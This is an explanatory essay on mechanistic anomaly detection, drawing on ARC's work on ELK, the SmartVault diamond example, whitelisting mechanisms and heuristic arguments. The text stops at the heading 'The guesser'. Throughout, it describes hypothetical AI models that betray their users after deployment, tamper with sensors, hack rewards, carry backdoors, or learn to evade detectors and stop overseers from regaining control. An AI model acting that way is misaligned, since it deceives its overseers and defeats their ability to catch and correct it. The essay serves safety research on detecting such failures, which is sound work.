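# Anomaly detection as a core problem of AI alignment

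## What does it mean for a model to behave unusually?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed safety technique for neural networks. It would flag an output that the model produced by a different internal process from the one behind its normal behaviour, even if the input and output both look ordinary. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what people intend. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, set out the proposal on 25 November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to ARC's December 2021 report. He and some of his colleagues hope that a reliable detector would go most of the way towards preventing the worst failures of advanced AI.

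Anomaly detection is needed because of how developers make neural networks. They adjust a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs score well on training data. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, and for large networks nobody can yet read it off the weights. In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano gives GPT-5.6, a recent language model from OpenAI, as an example. He can generate simple mathematics problems, run the model on them and see that it solves most of them, but he cannot predict that success rate by analysing how the model works. Good behaviour in testing is therefore much stronger evidence about what a network did than about what it will do when circumstances change.

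### Widgets

Anomaly detection is an old problem in industry and statistics. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, illustrated it with the example of a widget factory in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Nobody can define a bad widget, but the average widget is a good one. So an inspector takes several measurements of every widget and calculates the average and standard deviation (the typical spread) of each measurement. If a widget is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements, the factory considers it anomalous and does not sell it.

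The inspector needs no examples of bad widgets and no theory of how widgets go wrong. But the rule detects unusual widgets, which are only roughly the same as bad ones. The inspector may reject an exceptionally well-made widget and pass a cracked one of normal length and weight. How well the rule works depends heavily on what the inspector chooses to measure.

### Input, output and mechanism

The inputs and outputs of an AI model are not a good guide to whether it is working as it did before, though they are the obvious things to measure.

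Suppose a model has learned to add, and a user gives it two numbers larger than any in its training data. The input is out of distribution, meaning that the training or reference data do not represent inputs of its kind, and the sum is new as well. But if the model adds the numbers with its usual algorithm, nothing unusual has happened inside it, and Xu would not want a detector to raise an alarm.

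The reverse case came up in the same conversation. Imagine a model that checks the date before it acts. It behaves well through day 49, and from day 50 it attacks the people it works for. Its developers train it only up to day 40, then deploy it until day 60, so the check always gives the same result in training. A request on day 50 may match one from day 12 word for word, and day 50 is no more unusual than any other date, but the model handles the request in a way it never has before.

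Outputs can mislead just as badly. Xu also imagined an AI journalist that has always described what its cameras show. When a coup breaks out, the model starts inventing its reports. An invented report can read exactly like an honest one, so an editor who sees only the text can't tell which it is. If the model had covered the coup by its usual method, its behavior would have been normal even though the event was new.

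The mechanism changed in both the model that checks the date and the journalist. A mechanism is the internal process by which a model arrives at a particular output, though the term has no agreed formal definition. Xu told Filan, "I don't really know what I mean by mechanism." But some cases are clear. In a comment under Xu's post, Christiano offered a circuit that outputs 1 if condition A or condition B holds. The circuit produces the same output by a different mechanism depending on which condition holds. For a language model, ARC's post gives the example of a story in which one event happens at 12:03 and the model puts the next at 12:04. The model might arrive at 12:04 by treating the events as a minute apart, or by treating the second as scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first.

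MAD looks for differences of this sort without requiring anyone to understand the mechanisms involved. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a paper on detectors for language models, contrasts this with trying to understand every facet of a model's internal reasoning, because the detector only has to extract a signal that an episode is anomalous. The detector does need a standard of comparison, called the trusted set, which is a collection of cases in which researchers assume the model behaved well. The trusted set corresponds to the average widget.

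### The diamond in the vault

Most discussions of MAD return to a story told at length in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People look at predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to imitate those judgements, and a search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted video this model would judge to be good.

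A person can follow some action sequences, but many are too complicated. A complicated sequence that ends with the diamond on camera may have stopped the thief, or it may have put a fake on the pedestal or fed the camera a false picture. The last two are examples of sensor tampering, which means making measurements show a good outcome without bringing it about. Tampering can arise without any intent to deceive, because the search procedure selects for videos that look good, whether or not they show what really happened.

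More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install them. But they do not want to rely on cameras, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any number of sensors, and partly because the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. Xu told Filan that the diamond stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive. In his extreme version of the story, an AI system has killed almost everyone and hacked every camera and heartbeat monitor. A lone survivor, locked in a box with access to every sensor ever built, could not tell whether anyone else was alive.

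If the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after someone has tampered with it, its internal computation must somehow account for the tampering. In that limited sense the model "knows" what happened, although the predicted video does not show it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows about the world when its observable predictions do not show it.

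The natural first attempt is to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation. Developers would train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on the easy cases. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents about events into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. The two give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner needs the truth. Since no one can label those cases reliably, the training data cannot determine which one the developers will get.

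The 2022 post instead starts from cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault, and looks for the normal reason behind the model's predictions there. That reason might be that cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance well, so the normal reason no longer applies. To turn this into a method, ARC needs a precise definition of "reason". Its candidate is the heuristic explanation, a structured account of why a computation behaves as it does, which is weaker than a proof, open to revision and not necessarily readable by humans.

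### The abstract problem

ARC's post also states the problem in general terms. Let f be a function that assigns a real number to every input by combining an AI model with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set D, the value of f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x∗, the problem is to determine how much of the difference f(x∗) − E[f] is due to the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much is due to new ones.

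Suppose f is 1 when the model predicts a diamond on camera and 0 when it does not. In the trusted dataset D, the diamond is present in half the cases and f is 1 exactly when it is present, so E[f] is 0.5. On the new input x∗, f is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to explain. If the model predicts a diamond on x∗ because the diamond is there, the same reason that explained its predictions in D explains the whole difference. If it predicts a diamond because somebody has put a photograph in front of the lens, that reason explains none of the difference, even though f was also 1 in half of the trusted cases.

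An ordinary outlier detector checks whether x∗ itself appears to come from outside D. Here we want to detect whether f handles x∗ unusually, which is different because a model may behave anomalously on an innocuous member of D, or normally on an outlier. The choice of f also matters, since a detector built around "does the diamond appear safe?" covers only the reasons for that one property and not the rest of the model's behavior.

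### The failures in question

Sensor tampering is a special case of reward hacking, earning a high training score in ways the designers did not intend. Developers can penalise the instances they catch, but Christiano warned in a 2026 post that this may produce models that still seek reward and try harder to avoid the penalty.

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves other aims, which it will pursue once it can. The example in ARC's post is a video predictor whose real aim is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts accurately in training because training eliminates inaccurate models. After deployment, it gives deliberately false predictions when they would help bring about a robot rebellion.

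A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Backdoors matter to security, but ARC is interested in them mainly as test material, because a researcher who plants one knows which outputs it caused and can check whether a detector works. In the test ARC has in mind, the detector is given both the model and the triggering input, and only has to recognise the attack. ARC expects this to be far easier than inspecting an untriggered model to decide whether it contains a backdoor.

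### Looking inside

Developers already monitor their systems. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says that usually one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's tests of new models before release indicate that several of the properties this depends on are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. It concludes that written reasoning will become a poorer basis for monitoring as models grow more intelligent, though it calls both measures imperfect proxies. Even so, a monitor that reads only text has no access to reasoning that a model does not write down.

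The alternative is to use the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. An activation detector compares the activations on a new input with those on the trusted set, much as the inspector compares a new widget with the usual run. This is the most direct way to apply the factory's method to a network's internals, but activations can be unusual even when the mechanism that produced them is not.

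Researchers judge detectors of every kind partly by their false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. This rate has to be very low when real anomalies are rare. If a model answers a million requests a day and one of them is anomalous, a false positive rate of 1 per cent means about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most one true alarm.

Most detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three good widgets score 1, 2 and 5, and two bad ones score 4 and 6. There are six ways to pair a bad widget with a good one, and the bad widget scores higher in five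 of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC doesn't account for how rare anomalies are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise an overwhelming number of false alarms.

Some failures are so rare that no feasible number of test runs would produce one. Besides anomaly detection, ARC works on low probability estimation, the separate task of estimating how often a model would produce such failures.

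## Why might detecting anomalies be enough?

Nobody knows how to build a powerful AI system that will certainly never do anything catastrophic. MAD has an easier goal. Developers do not have to remove every bad behaviour before deploying the model, as long as they can flag bad outputs when the model produces them. They also do not have to recognise those outputs as bad, because the detector flags anything the model produced for unusual reasons.

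An easier goal is only worth pursuing if reaching it gets us most of what we wanted. The argument that this one would rests on four premises:

1. The model behaves acceptably on the trusted set.
2. If the model did something catastrophic, the act would come from a mechanism that was not at work on the trusted set.
3. A detector would flag the new mechanism before the act did any harm.
4. People could then block the act, judge whether it was bad, and train the model on their judgement.

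If all four premises hold, a rare and disastrous failure becomes the kind of mistake that machine learning already handles routinely. Someone marks an output as wrong, and the model learns not to repeat it. None of the premises requires anyone to understand how the model works or to have foreseen the catastrophe.

### Catastrophes and low stakes

Christiano divided the alignment problem this way long before he proposed MAD. In *learning with catastrophes*, first posted in May 2016, he defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Ordinary training is poorly suited to preventing such events, because a model usually learns to avoid a mistake only after making it and receiving a low score.

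Christiano imagines an oracle, perhaps a quality-assurance analyst, who reads the record of an episode and decides whether the system made a catastrophically bad decision. Developers can consult the oracle during training, even about episodes that never took place, but not while the system is acting, because there is no time to wait for an analyst. With unlimited queries, they could solve the problem by running the system in every possible environment before each real episode and adding every catastrophe the oracle found to the training data with a reward of −1. But there are far too many possible environments to search. Christiano suggests training an adversary to look for the dangerous ones, but warns that this has serious problems and probably can't work on its own.

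With an anomaly detector, developers would not have to search for the dangerous input in advance. They could rely on the detector to flag it when it appeared. The detector would have to work as fast as the model, but the analyst could take as long as necessary to examine the flagged cases.

In a later post, *low stakes alignment*, Christiano splits alignment roughly into two parts, which he calls low stakes and handling catastrophes. In a low-stakes situation, the system's average behavior over a long period matters, but no small set of decisions matters much. Developers can therefore keep retraining the system. When the inputs change, it may behave badly for a while, but it adapts as new data come in, and its bad decisions in the meantime do little harm.

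He also states this as a formula. Suppose the system makes T decisions, no single decision can change the expected value of the outcome by more than ρ, and developers can retrain the system on the data from a decision only after d more decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss relative to an aligned system on the order of ρd√T. The average loss per decision then falls as T grows. Take ρ = 1 and d = 10, and ignore constant factors. Over 10,000 decisions the total loss is 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form for convex loss functions, which have no misleading local minima. The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expects a similar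 bound to hold for them, on heuristic grounds.

If a detector blocked every act that could be catastrophic, the worst result of a single decision would be an ordinary mistake or an unnecessary refusal. That would make ρ in the formula small, and retraining could correct the remaining errors. But because ρ is a maximum, a detector that catches most catastrophic acts but not all of them leaves ρ unchanged.

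Better supervision in training would not remove the need to detect anomalies. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an earlier episode of Filan's podcast, Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, credited Christiano with distinguishing hard oversight from high stakes. Ziegler said that even with a perfect training signal, developers could get a system that plays along perfectly during training and then fails. A really intelligent system with some influence over the world could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions.

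### One tool for two failures

Researchers usually treat sensor tampering and sudden betrayal as separate problems. Filan described the difference to Xu roughly like this. Suppose developers reward an AI when cameras show living people and when people write notes saying they like what it is doing. In a sudden betrayal, the AI never cared about these signals. It produces them in training, then ignores them and does what it wants. In sensor tampering, the AI does care about the signals but finds new ways to produce them, such as building humanoid robots for the cameras to film and writing the notes itself.

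A better reward would not obviously fix the AI that never cared about the reward, and an AI that sincerely pursues the reward will still fake the notes if that is easier. The two problems are therefore usually treated separately. Xu hoped that they were "not as different as they've historically been conceptualized". In both cases, the AI no longer selects its actions by the mechanism it used in training. A detector could look for that change without checking specifically for deception or hacked sensors. The diagram of research problems in Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* similarly shows progress on telling mechanisms apart feeding into both ELK and what ARC calls alignment robustness, or "high-stakes alignment" in a slightly more formal version.

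Christiano thought the idea might extend to stranger failures. In the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, he described an AI that honestly predicts the world but suspects it is in a simulation built to influence predictors like itself. It makes reasonable predictions in ordinary conditions, but at a key moment it concludes that its simulators are about to introduce an error and changes its prediction to match. This AI has no hidden ambition, but it would behave much like a deceptively aligned one, and a detector should flag it for the same reasons.

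The detector has to do more for ELK than for betrayal, though. To guard against betrayal, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise those more closely, since people who look carefully may be able to see what the model is about to do. ELK is about cases that people cannot judge even when they look, so the detector itself has to be right about unfamiliar situations. Xu expected a detector that worked only on familiar kinds of input to help with deceptive alignment, or possibly just some of it, but not to be much use for ELK.

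### Is every catastrophe an anomaly?

The premise about the trusted set is surprisingly weak, since it doesn't require the model to be good or well-motivated. Xu's standard was that "it has murdered zero humans on a particular training set", which a deceptively aligned model can meet. A separate difficulty is whether anyone can assemble a large record of cases and be sure that nothing terrible is hidden in it.

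It is much less clear that every catastrophic act would come from a new mechanism, and the detector would miss any that did not. The approach can still work if some anomalies are harmless, although people would waste time on them.

Filan raised the doubt using the example of an AI that attacks on day 50. The AI forms the same plan every day, checks the date and does what the plan prescribes, so its attack may not involve a new mechanism. Xu answered by considering what would explain the AI's good behaviour in training. Anyone who examined the system would see that it was ready to attack if the date check gave a different result, and would want to know why it never attacked. The explanation would have to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result is different, so the explanation no longer applies.

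Christiano makes a similar argument about the video predictor that wants paperclips. The same parts of the network produce its honest and dishonest answers. But on the trusted set, its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed. After deployment, the variation comes from its strategy. An explanation of the variation on the trusted set would therefore leave out the variation after deployment, and the hope is that an algorithm could detect this.

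Both arguments depend on how finely we describe a mechanism. Filan pointed out that at a high enough level, a scheming AI does the same thing every day: it waits until it can take over. On that description, the takeover is nothing new. To count it as an anomaly, we need a description detailed enough to include the AI's belief about whether it would succeed. But if the description is too detailed, every new name or date will count as a new mechanism. Nobody has yet said precisely how detailed it should be.

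Some disasters would involve no new mechanism under any reasonable description. A model might calculate drug doses with a formula that was correct for every patient in the trusted set but is fatally wrong for someone with a rare condition. Or a model that has always answered chemistry questions helpfully might help a poisoner. *Low stakes alignment* describes a slower case, in which safeguards prevent anyone from changing anything important quickly, but things could still get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". If each piece comes from the model's usual way of working, there is no anomaly for the detector to flag.

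So I think it is fair to restrict the premise to failures in which the model starts working differently than it did before. These include the betrayals and tampering that ARC worries about most, but they don't include every possible catastrophe.

### When inputs keep coming from the same distribution

The argument is strongest if the world does not change. Xu called this the in-distribution problem. Suppose the inputs are an endless series of independent draws from one distribution, and the AI betrays its users on one input in a billion. Testing it on a million inputs will almost certainly reveal no betrayals. Xu proposed whitelisting every mechanism that was active in the trusted set and flagging everything else.

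There is a limit on how many false alarms this would produce. A feature is any yes-or-no fact about how the model processes an input, such as "the date check came out false". If we choose one feature before looking at any data, it can appear for the first time on draw N + 1 only if it occurs exactly once in the N + 1 draws, on the last one. Because the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, a single occurrence is equally likely to fall in any of the N + 1 positions. So the chance that the feature first appears on draw N + 1 is at most 1/(N + 1), however common or rare the feature is.

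If a feature occurs with probability p on each draw, the chance that it first appears on draw N + 1 is p(1 − p)^N. This is small for a common feature, which will almost certainly have appeared earlier, and for a very rare one, which is unlikely to appear on that draw. The worst case is p = 1/(N + 1), where the chance is about 0.37/(N + 1) for large N.

With k features, the chance that at least one of them first appears on draw N + 1 is at most k/(N + 1). With 1,000 features and a million trusted cases, the chance of a false alarm on the next input is therefore at most about 0.1 per cent, and it falls as the record grows. If inspectors whitelist each harmless feature after first seeing it, 1,000 features can cause at most 1,000 false alarms over the system's life.

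The bound applies to the procedure as a whole, before any data is drawn. It does not give the chance that a feature will appear in the next draw after N clean ones. That chance is the feature's own frequency, which nobody knows.

Despite these few false alarms, the whitelist rule can catch betrayals too rare to show up in testing. A million clean tests are evidence only that betrayals are not much more common than one in a million, so a model that answers a million requests a day could still commit one every day. If betrayal involves a feature on the list that never occurred in the trusted set, the rule flags the first betrayal without needing a prior example, even if betrayals happen only once in a trillion inputs.

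But the bound is useful only if k, the number of features, is much smaller than N, the number of trusted cases. Xu spoke of a false positive rate on the order of one in a million for a million samples, which is right for one or a few features. If there are more features than trusted cases, the bound can exceed 1, and then it places no limit on the false positive rate. A large network could easily have that many features, particularly if combinations of features count.

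### A world full of new events

Filan's main objection to Xu was that new things happen all the time, even if the underlying distribution stays the same. They spoke in 2023, shortly after a brief armed mutiny in Russia, and Filan said that however many news stories an AI journalist has seen, something will eventually happen that was in none of them. If the detector flags the AI's response to such an event, the AI can't do its job when something important happens. If the detector lets new responses through, it may also let through one that kills everybody in a way nobody can see.

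Filan argued, in effect, that k in the bound is enormous. Xu's reply amounted to saying that we should count kinds of reasoning instead of kinds of event. The world is so varied that almost every input is new in some respect, yet ordinary models do not behave erratically each time. Presumably they apply methods that work across many cases, as the AI journalist does when it covers a coup in its usual way.

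Filan was not satisfied, and raised two cases that seem to involve new reasoning as well as new events. In one, an AI commanding the Russian army has to decide what to do when part of that army rebels. In the other, someone learning chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection", and ARC has no settled way to tell a new good response from a new bad one.

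The distribution does not stay the same in practice either. Xu's rule flags anything that was constant in training and later changes, which is how it catches the attack on day 50. As he noted, it would also flag a harmless model that had only been given dates before 2023 and then received one from 2024. The bound does not apply to that case, because the distribution that produced the trusted set contained no dates in 2024.

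### What happens after a flag

Even a detector that works has to act in time, but often it could. An AI that kills people to reach a goal must first plan to do so, and the detector could pick up the unusual planning before the AI acts. When a model answers a question, its developers can hold the answer back until the detector has finished. Deciding when to step in is harder if the harm builds up over many small actions.

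If the detector flags an input, Christiano would shut the system down and retrain it on that input. Xu described a similar routine, in which people carefully inspect the flagged case, add the mechanism to the whitelist if it is harmless, and otherwise give the model a negative reward. Xu admitted that what happens at this stage is "a bit confusing". He thought the routine suited a world that does not change too fast, where the AI mostly does normal things and people can take their time over the exceptions.

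Retraining could encourage models to evade detection. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that the behaviour of agents rewarded for subtly wrong goals could change abruptly. It proposes anomaly detection as a remedy, possibly as part of the training objective. But training would then favour anything that satisfied the detector, including ways of fooling it, so the detector would have to withstand a determined adversary. In *returning to arc*, Christiano has a related worry that if developers respond to each failure by regaining control and retraining, a powerful model that tries to avoid penalties has an incentive to stop them from noticing the failure or regaining control.

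So a model that has been through this process may have stopped betraying people, or it may have learned to do it less noticeably. Developers could avoid this problem by discarding flagged outputs instead of training on them. But then the model would keep trying to betray people, and the detector would have to catch every attempt.

Christiano's 2022 post describes two situations in which flagging an anomaly would not be enough. One is when even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and the AI has to do something drastic and unprecedented to deflect it. If the detector blocks the attempt, everybody dies.

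The other is when nobody can judge the flagged case. Christiano wrote in 2016 that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. He wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that was more competent than the system in training. In *returning to arc*, he says that even people optimistic about monitoring and control typically expect those methods to fail at some point, when humans with advice they can't trust can't recognise malicious behaviour "even if pointed out to them". A flag does little more than point something out. People could reject everything they don't understand, but they would also lose the system's most original work.

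Anomaly detection also doesn't determine what to train the model towards. A detector compares the model with its own past, so it won't flag a model that keeps giving the same mediocre advice. Christiano's argument for retraining in low-stakes situations assumes a good objective, and he regards finding one as the main remaining difficulty. Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also treats the choice of objective as a separate problem in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published in June 2026. He lists "something to align to" among the things ARC needs, meaning a well-defined mathematical function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. The function could be too slow to use in practice, but it has to exist. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's work.

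### One component among several

Most of the field has given anomaly detection a smaller role. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (wider hazards such as cyberattacks). They list anomaly detection as one of three topics under monitoring and put the search for backdoors under another, although ARC treats detecting backdoor attacks as a test case for MAD.

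Hendrycks and colleagues model their approach on organisations that run nuclear power plants or aircraft carriers. Detectors warn the operators of hazards, and can trigger a fail-safe and call in a person when someone misuses the system in a new way. The researchers want few false alarms, because operators who hear too many suffer from alarm fatigue. They also want detectors to help explain how an anomaly arose and to separate nuisances from real dangers.

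A detector can be good enough for this role but far from good enough for the sufficiency argument. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of dangerous acts. Alone, it misses one in ten. With two other safeguards that are equally good and fail independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three. But this calculation depends heavily on independence, which Christiano doubts we will have. He thinks the points at which existing monitoring and control methods break down are highly correlated, and that the methods could all fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If he is right, adding more of the same safeguards will help less than the calculation suggests, and there is more reason to look for one that could work alone.

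Existing detectors are better suited to supporting other safety methods than to replacing them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* found that some do well on some tasks, but none is effective across all models and tasks. It concludes that the techniques may be useful when the stakes are low, but probably need to improve before anyone uses them when the stakes are high. For anomaly detection to be enough, it would have to work in those high-stakes cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, lists anomaly detection as one of several ways to monitor a model's internals, along with methods such as training classifiers to recognise malicious intent in the activations and raising an alarm when unexpected features become active.

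ARC's researchers have never been confident that the stronger version will work. In 2023 Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was "we just get nothing", though he expected MAD to solve both deceptive alignment and ELK if ARC was right about the basic idea.

In his post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer writes that a working version of MAD would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. Yet he marks MAD as "(Optional)" in his list of ingredients, since ARC's main plan is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic about MAD, but work on it is mostly on hold. Winer says he can't begin to explain how it would work, and that nobody has managed to turn the hope into a precise mathematical conjecture.

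## How could an explanation of normal behaviour expose an abnormal case?

ARC outlined a detector in 2022. Researchers would first explain why the model behaves as it does on the trusted set. For each new case, they would then check whether the same explanation covered it. The difficulty is defining what an explanation is and what it means for one to cover a case.

### What needs explaining

In the SmartVault, the behaviour to explain is that the model so often predicts a diamond on camera. The diamond's image covers many pixels, the views from different cameras agree, and the stone keeps its shape and position from frame to frame. Random pixels would almost never look like this, so something about the model must account for it.

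After training, a model's weights alone determine what it does with an input, so it should be possible to explain the pattern in its behaviour from the weights and the inputs, without mentioning training. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post therefore sets aside the explanation that developers trained the model to match reality and real diamonds tend to stay where they are.

The explanation depends on the model. A very simple predictor might treat objects as basic and assume they persist. A more complex one might simulate physics, in which case the explanation would involve light and a stable arrangement of atoms.

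The details of an explanation determine which cases it covers. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. The arrangement of atoms normally stays the same because the forces between them hold it in place against small disturbances. The robbery was an enormous disturbance, which the robber engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged. The normal explanation therefore does not apply, even though the cameras show nothing unusual and the atoms are arranged as before.

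### Leaving reasons out

The explanation of normal behaviour, which ARC calls π, may also cover a case of tampering, so flagging only the cases it does not cover may not be enough. A good predictor can also predict what a camera will show after someone tampers with it. Even if the trusted set contains no tampering, tampering may have had a small chance of occurring there, and the best explanation would then include it alongside the innocent reasons. Researchers can't simply remove the part about tampering, because they may not know which part it is.

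ARC's answer is to try leaving out every part that is small enough to be the bad one. A sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in π and ignores the rest. The test has four steps:

1. Find an explanation π of the behaviour on the trusted set.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour due to bad reasons there.
3. Call a sub-explanation "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set.
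4. When the behaviour occurs on a new input, find the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of it. If that one fails to account for it, flag the case.

The simplest version assumes that the reasons are separate and that each one has a weight, its share of the cases. Suppose the model predicts a diamond in 10,000 trusted cases, for four reasons:

| Why the diamond appears | Weight | Cases |
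|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes near it | 0.70 | 7,000 |
| A thief tries the door and the lock holds | 0.2992 | 2,992 |
| Somebody feeds the camera a false picture | 0.0005 | 5 |
| An earthquake shakes the pedestal and a clamp holds the diamond | 0.0003 | 3 |

The owner does not know which reasons are bad. She believes only that bad ones account for fewer than one case in a thousand, so she sets ε = 0.001. A sub-explanation is then plausibly good if its weights add up to at least 0.999, which means it can leave at most ten cases unexplained.

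A plausibly good sub-explanation must include the quiet days and the lock, because each accounts for thousands of cases. It can leave out tampering, which lowers the total to 0.9995, the earthquake, which lowers it to 0.9997, or both, which lowers it to 0.9992. Counting the full explanation, there are four plausibly good sub-explanations.

Suppose the model predicts a diamond in a new case. If the diamond is there because the lock held, all four sub-explanations account for the prediction and the case passes. If somebody has fed the camera a false picture, a sub-explanation that leaves out tampering does not account for the prediction, so the test flags the case. If an earthquake shook the pedestal and the clamp held, a sub-explanation that leaves out the earthquake does not account for the prediction, so the test flags this case too, although nothing is wrong.

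In this simple setting, the test catches every case due entirely to bad reasons, as long as the owner has chosen ε correctly. The set of all good reasons leaves out no more than ε, so it is plausibly good, and it does not account for any case that a bad reason produced. The test also flags reasons that do not appear in π, since no sub-explanation covers them.

The drawback is that the test flags every reason with a weight of ε or less, not just tampering. Because the earthquake is rarer than the tampering, any ε large enough to flag the tampering would also flag the earthquake. An ε of 0.0004, for example, would pass the tampering and still flag the earthquake. To flag only the tampering, the owner would need a trusted set with less of it. If only one case in 10,000 involved tampering, she could set ε to 0.0002, and the test would flag the tampering and pass the earthquake.

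False alarms of this kind are rare in the example, occurring in three of 10,000 ordinary cases. They would be much more common if normal behaviour had many small causes. Christiano imagines a model with a billion equally important kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion. The test could not distinguish any of these from tampering, so it would flag every case. He still considers the problem mild and manageable. Developers could make ε smaller, or have the AI propose a range of plans that work for the usual mixture of reasons. Any plausibly good sub-explanation would then account for nearly all of the range.

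He is more worried about an AI that protects the diamond by a good method that never appeared in the trusted set. He has suggested using a second sensor to tell such methods from tampering.

### Terms in a sum

The test works only if there are limits on what counts as a sub-explanation. In the example, a sub-explanation that leaves out the lock cannot cover any of the 2,992 cases in which the lock held.

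Suppose instead that any rule for sorting cases into explained and unexplained could be a sub-explanation. One such rule would count every case, trusted or new, as explained except last Tuesday, when a thief tried the door and the lock held. This rule loses almost nothing on the trusted set, so it is plausibly good, but it leaves last Tuesday unexplained. Since we could write a similar rule for any other case, the test would flag everything.

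Someone free to choose any rule could also make any given case count as explained, which is the danger Christiano's post describes. Either way, the result would depend on who wrote the rule, not on what the model did. Christiano therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, with each mechanism kept or dropped as a whole.

The mechanisms in a real network overlap, and the effect of one may depend on several others, so an explanation of the network will not be a list of separate reasons with weights. A related proposal would delete parts of the explanation and check whether the cameras still agreed with one another. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, discusses this proposal in a post also called *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, and says he never understood how deleting part of an explanation is supposed to work. For example, part of the reason an honest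 AI keeps the diamond safe is that gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted picture would become incoherent without that fact.

In ARC's original test, gravity would have to stay in the explanation because almost every trusted case depends on it. But we can't tell from this whether a fact that matters in only a few cases would also have to stay. To decide that, we would need to know what the rest of the explanation predicts without the fact, and Matolcsi writes that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm.

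### Reasoning without proof

An explanation has to be a formal object for a computer to take it apart. A mathematical proof is one, but even simple properties of a large network may have no manageable proof. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks are doing internally, accept less certainty than a proof gives. But they usually aim for an account that people can understand, and a network may not work in a way that people can understand.

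In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for heuristic explanations formal enough for a machine to check, which they call heuristic arguments.

The approach starts from a rule of thumb that mathematicians already use, called the presumption of independence. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we multiply the two to estimate the probability that both happen. Similarly, for quantities X and Y, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y.

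We can use the density of primes to estimate how many twin primes there are, meaning pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. The same reasoning gives about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

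The same reasoning gives the same estimate for primes that differ by 1, but that estimate is completely wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Anyone who notices this should abandon the estimate. For twin primes, the known corrections are much smaller and raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Like these corrections, a heuristic argument brings in a relationship that the default guess left out.

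Estimates about computations can go wrong in the same way. Christiano and his co-authors describe a small logic circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. If each value is 1 with probability 3/8 and the two are independent, the circuit outputs 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. But the two values share an input, which makes them highly correlated, and the true probability is only 16/64. Accounting for the shared input should lower the estimate. ARC hopes to correct estimates this way for neural networks, which are far larger computations.

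### The guesser

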